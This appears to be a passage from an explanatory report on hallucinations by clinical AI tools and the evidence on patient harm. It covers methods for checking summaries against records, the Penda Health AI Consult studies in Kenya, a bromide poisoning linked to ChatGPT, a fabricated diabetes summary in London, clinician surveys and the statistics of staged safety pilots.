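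Other comparisons also favour working in steps. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* found that, with every model tested, the Stanford method included more of the expected facts than a single prompt, though it cost more to run. In *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, five clinicians compared health summaries for 30 people, written by an agent and by its underlying model alone. They judged the citations credible in 77.6% of cases for the agent and 42.7% for the model. They also judged that 15% of the agent's summaries could cause mild harm and 2% could cause moderate to severe harm.

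### Checking each claim against the record

*AgenticSum* (2026) argues that dividing the work into steps isn't enough to keep a clinical summary faithful, because the steps themselves provide no reliable sign of which statements lack support. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a system that looks for such statements:

1. A model splits the text into single statements, and splits the patient's record into facts in the same way.
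2. For each statement, the system retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best version.
3. The model labels the statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and gives a reason.

According to one AI summary in the study, doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact found nursing notes showing that they had intubated the patient for a procedure, and labelled the statement "not supported". A reader could easily have missed the error, since the patient did have septic shock and had been intubated.

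To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians labelling each statement. On AI-written summaries, VeriFact agreed with their combined verdict on 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. The clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% of the claims and 84.7% of the sentences. Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and judged the summaries, so a model can usefully check its own work when it is given the source.

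As with the detector that checked Epic's summaries, high agreement means less when most statements are supported. When at least one clinician had labelled a claim "not supported", the clinicians agreed with one another only 34.0% of the time. The 92.7% agreement is therefore a poor guide to how many errors the system would catch.

VeriFact doesn't look for omissions, and it treats everything in the record as true, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge. How it labeled the false diabetes line would depend on when a hospital ran it. Before the doctor signed the scribe's note, the older record would contain nothing about diabetes, and the system should label the line "not addressed". It would give the same label to anything else the patient mentioned for the first time that day, so the transcript is a better source for checking a scribe. After the doctor signed the note, VeriFact would probably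 label the diabetes line "supported".

### Revising with a detector

An unsupported statement still has to be corrected after it is found. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, used a detector to mark the doubtful parts of a summary and a model to rewrite them, repeating both steps until the detector found nothing more or the system reached a set limit. They also trained the model on pairs of summaries from before and after revision, so that its first drafts would be more like the revised versions. The summaries turned notes on a hospital stay into instructions for the patient to take home. Clinicians counted the hallucinations without knowing which method had produced each text.

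| Method, using Llama 3.1 8B | Unsupported statements | Contradictions of the source | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First draft | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Revised without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revised with the better detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Trained on revised summaries | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Asking the model to revise its own text without a detector didn't help overall, because it removed contradictions but added unsupported statements. Using the detector lowered the total from 29 to 22, although that drop could be chance. Training on the revisions had the largest effect, and it removed only unsupported statements. All three methods scored higher for relevance than the first draft, so the model doesn't seem to have reduced hallucinations simply by writing less, but the researchers didn't count omissions.

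Training on instructions that clinicians had written nearly doubled the hallucinations, to 57, probably because clinicians include things they know from elsewhere, and a model that imitates them learns to add details that aren't in the notes it receives. The smaller gains from detectors also vary across models. With the same kind of training, the count fell from 26 to 13 for Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 15 to 13 for Google's Gemma 3 4B.

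## What is known of harm in practice

A few published cases describe patients who were harmed, or received care they didn't need, after an AI system gave a bad answer or a false summary. These cases are too few, and were collected too haphazardly, to show how often this happens. The largest studies of patients' outcomes come from one network of clinics in Kenya. Clinicians there made fewer mistakes with an AI tool, and reviewers found no patient injured by its advice, but the studies were too small to rule out rare injuries.

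### Fewer errors in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check notes as the clinician writes them. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

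*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the AI tool with 49 who didn't, from January to April 2025. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the authors worked there. The reported total is 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who didn't know about the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The error rates in the last two columns follow from the published reductions.

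| Kind of error | Reduction with the tool (95% confidence interval) | Visits with an error, no tool | Visits with an error, tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | 32% (22–41%) | 28% | 19% |
| Tests ordered | 10% (1–19%) | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7–24%) | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% (7–18%) | 57% | 49% |

The raters found a treatment error in about half of the visits even when clinicians had the tool. They saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so part of the improvement may be better record-keeping. A clinician who asked about a symptom but didn't write down the answer could have been rated lower for it. The raters also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error (0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This matters less, because random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the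 groups rather than create one.

The benefit depended on clinicians acting on the alerts. In the first month, diagnostic errors fell by 6% and treatment errors by 4%, but both drops could have been due to chance. Penda then coached its staff and told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%.

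Patients in the AI group did not report feeling noticeably better than those in the other group. When Penda telephoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8% in the AI group said they were no better, against 4.3% in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered, and their answers may be a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

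Korom and colleagues found no case in which the AI tool's advice caused harm. This finding rests on 12 safety reports from staff, seven of them in the AI group. In three of the seven, the tool had failed to prevent a problem, such as a prescription for a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. One patient in each group died, and the software had generated red alerts about both. The study design hid the alerts in the group without the tool. The patient who died in the AI group was an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen. The infant was seen early in the study, when red alerts didn't always appear on screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts in this case.

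Twelve reports are very few for nearly 40,000 visits, given that physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits they checked. If bad advice from the tool had led to an unnecessary prescription, probably nobody would have reported it.

### How a tool can hallucinate and still reduce errors

A tool of this kind removes some errors and adds others:

change in errors = (harmful advice × share followed) − (existing errors × share corrected)

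In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an audit of an earlier version of AI Consult, reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 responses (7.8%). Only 50 responses contained hallucinations, so at least 65 of the harmful ones contained none. Harmful advice appeared in the final record, in whole or in part, in 67 visits. In 118 visits, the tool helped to reduce a risk that was already in the clinician's notes. Follow-up reviews found no patient who had suffered because of the harmful advice. The comparison of 118 with 67 favours the tool, but it does not account for how serious each risk or error was.

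The audit also reports that clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful advice and only 22% of the helpful advice. This difference may reflect how the audit counted adoption rather than misplaced trust. When the researchers rechecked the advice that reviewers had classed as a major concern, they found that most of it was a failure to object, for example to a wrong treatment the clinician had already chosen. A clinician "adopts" such advice by doing nothing, whereas adopting helpful advice means changing the plan. If the minor cases were similar, the 67 also overstates how many new errors the tool introduced.

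Whether a tool does more good than harm depends heavily on how many errors clinicians make without it. Suppose a tool leads them to correct 20% of their errors but introduces a new error in 2% of visits. Per 100 visits, it would remove seven errors and add two in a clinic where 35% of visits contain an error, but remove one and add two in a clinic where 5% do. The errors removed and added would be equal if 10% of visits contained an error, so a tool that helps in a busy Nairobi clinic could make care worse in a specialist unit where errors are rare.

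The Kenyan results for AI Consult are weak evidence about the safety of AI scribes, because the two tools are used at different stages. AI Consult comments on a plan that a clinician has already made, so a false alert can harm a patient only if it leads the clinician to change a sound decision. An AI scribe writes the first draft of the note, and anything it invents stays there unless somebody removes it.

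Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinician credited an AI tool, AI Consult, with helping to prevent a missed diagnosis. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard an abnormal sound in an infant's heart and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," Njeri said.

### A randomised trial of the same tool

A later trial in Penda's clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patient outcomes. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, who saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned hospital care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

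Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the other.

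This result is consistent with the earlier study. Many illnesses in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, so a wrong prescription for a cold rarely shows up as a treatment failure. The trial could reliably detect only a large effect, a fall from 2% to 1%. It also didn't repeat the coaching that had preceded most of the improvement in the earlier study.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with red alerts, and judged 42 (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The sample left out green lights, so it can't show how often the tool approved a dangerous plan. Reviewers linked none of the trial's six deaths and 27 hospital admissions to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues stress that this doesn't establish safety, because a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in events this rare.

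Outside Kenya, there is even less evidence. Normand and colleagues cite a systematic review of AI for medication safety that found only one study in a real clinical setting and concluded that nobody yet knows whether these systems reduce harm from medicines.

### A man poisoned by bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025), published in an *Annals of Internal Medicine* journal, describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced it for three months with sodium bromide bought online. His blood bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, when the upper limit of normal is 7.3. He became paranoid, saw and heard things that weren't there, and spent three weeks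 in hospital before he recovered.

His doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody can verify what he asked or what answer he got from ChatGPT. When they asked an older version, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It also included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

If the man got a similar answer, it may not have contained a false statement, because bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, though not in food. The failure would then resemble the insulin advice that Healey and colleagues tested, where the model's answer relied on an assumption about the situation that needed checking first. The poisoning is well documented, but the evidence for the chatbot's part in it is the patient's account and a later test with a different conversation.

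### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

The second case is closer to the earlier example of an invented diabetes entry. In July 2025, *Fortune* reported that a London man without diabetes had been invited to a diabetic eye screening. His record contained a summary by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health. The summary listed type 2 diabetes and probable heart disease, but he had seen a doctor about tonsillitis. It also gave the address of a hospital that doesn't exist, "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

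In this case the AI's text is known, and much of it was plainly fabricated. It led to an unnecessary invitation, and *Fortune* reported no injury. How the summary got past review has not been verified. The practice said a member of staff noticed and corrected the mistakes but then accidentally saved the original version, which it called a one-off human error. If that is right, the hallucination entered the record even though the reviewer caught it, and catch rates from experiments don't include this kind of failure.

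Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that the patient body Healthwatch England found similar errors in other English patients' records, where AI scribes had got drug names and diagnoses wrong. None of the 27 AI scribe products in use had the regulatory status of a medical device.

### What clinicians say they have seen

Surveys suggest that most clinicians who use AI have encountered a hallucination. Kim and colleagues, whose tests of medical models appear earlier, also surveyed 70 clinicians in several countries. They found that 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these could harm patients, though the survey did not count actual injuries. Neither percentage matches a whole number of people out of 70, so some respondents probably skipped the questions.

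Surveys can overstate how many clinicians have encountered a hallucination, because people with a relevant experience to report are more likely to respond. For example, if half of 1,000 clinicians have encountered one, and 12% of that half respond but only 1% of the others do, there will be 60 responses from the first group and 5 from the second. The survey result would then be 92%, when the true figure is 50%.

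The figure could also be accurate even if the error rate is low. If 1% of a model's answers contained a hallucination, a clinician would have a 92% chance of receiving at least one in 250 answers (1 − 0.99^250). The question also covered any use in practice or research, so a made-up reference in a draft article would count.

A survey by ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, gives a much lower figure. Among 124 respondents, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Another 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

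The two surveys covered different periods and asked different groups of people. Safety managers may rarely use the tools themselves, so they know mainly about errors that others have told them about. The 35% who were unsure may be the most informative group, because knowing about such errors is their job.

### Why incident reports miss these events

A hospital records a hallucination as an incident only if someone notices the error, recognises that AI made it, and reports it. Suppose 100 hallucinations affect patients' care. If staff notice 30 of them, trace half of those to AI, and report a fifth of the ones they trace, the hospital receives three reports.

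Each of these steps is difficult. The harm may look like the ordinary course of an illness, as when a patient given too little antibiotic gets worse. A false line in a signed note looks like the doctor's own mistake. The London practice blamed human error, and the case might have been filed under record-keeping in an incident system that allowed only one cause per report. Patients who consult a chatbot at home may not tell their doctor.

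Staff may also not report the errors they notice. HIT Consultant, a trade publication, reports that ECRI found a "culture of blame" in healthcare that discourages people from reporting safety concerns and near misses. A doctor who reports that an AI scribe invented a diagnosis also reveals that they signed the note containing it.

In August 2026, ECRI expanded its Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential service that has collected reports of faulty medical devices since 1972, to cover AI explicitly. It accepts reports of wrong outputs, malfunctions and unsafe behaviour by AI tools, including errors caught before they reached a patient. ECRI's staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, they alert manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. ECRI says that no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools produce wrong outputs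 or how often those outputs reach patients.

The expanded network should help to identify kinds of failure, such as a scribe that regularly confuses two drug names. But its reports, like others from practice, can't show how often the tools make errors. A rise in reports could mean that the tools had got worse, that more hospitals were using them, or that staff had heard about the network. The ranking in ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* also calls for caution, because it reflects ECRI's judgement of where the dangers lie, not a count of injuries. ECRI based it on incident investigations, reporting databases and tests of devices.

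More systematic monitoring has begun for some products. ECRI (2026) announced in December that it had won a contract from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to monitor how AI-enabled medical devices perform in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop the method. It also reports that ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, urged buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can switch a device off.

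However, a programme for medical devices may miss many of the tools that hallucinate. None of the 27 English AI scribes had medical device status, and the Kenyan device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit.

### What a staged pilot can detect

Doctors can also check a new system's output from the first patient and relax the checks in stages. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a visit to a doctor, Becker's Hospital Review reported that month. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on checks only a weekly sample.

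If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, the chance of 100 correct prescriptions in a row is 0.97^100, or about 5%. More generally, after *n* cases without an error, the highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

which is close to 3/*n*. This assumes that the reviewer notices every error. The last column shows the result if reviewers notice only one error in three, which is roughly how the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment performed.

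| Cases with no error found | Highest plausible rate if reviewers notice every error | If they notice one in three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The first stage protects patients better than the second, because a physician can stop a wrong prescription before anyone uses it. The weekly samples detect rare errors slowly. If the system issued 1,000 prescriptions a week, 0.5% of them wrong, and a physician checked 20, an error would turn up in the sample once every ten weeks on average. In that time, about 50 patients would receive a wrong prescription. The count should also start again whenever the company changes the model, since 500 correct prescriptions by one version are limited evidence about the next.

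Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. This should prevent it from inventing drugs and limit the harm from most mistakes, but it could still recommend something unsuitable, such as a retinoid cream (if the list includes one) for a pregnant patient. A good safety record with acne creams would be weak evidence that a system prescribing warfarin or insulin is safe.

In the Kenyan trial, reviewers linked no serious event to the tool among the 4,693 patients in the AI group whose outcomes they analysed. By the same calculation, the true rate could be as high as about 0.064%, or one patient in 1,600. At that rate, the tool would contribute to roughly 250 serious events a year across Penda's approximately 400,000 annual visits, and the trial would still have had a one in twenty chance of finding none.
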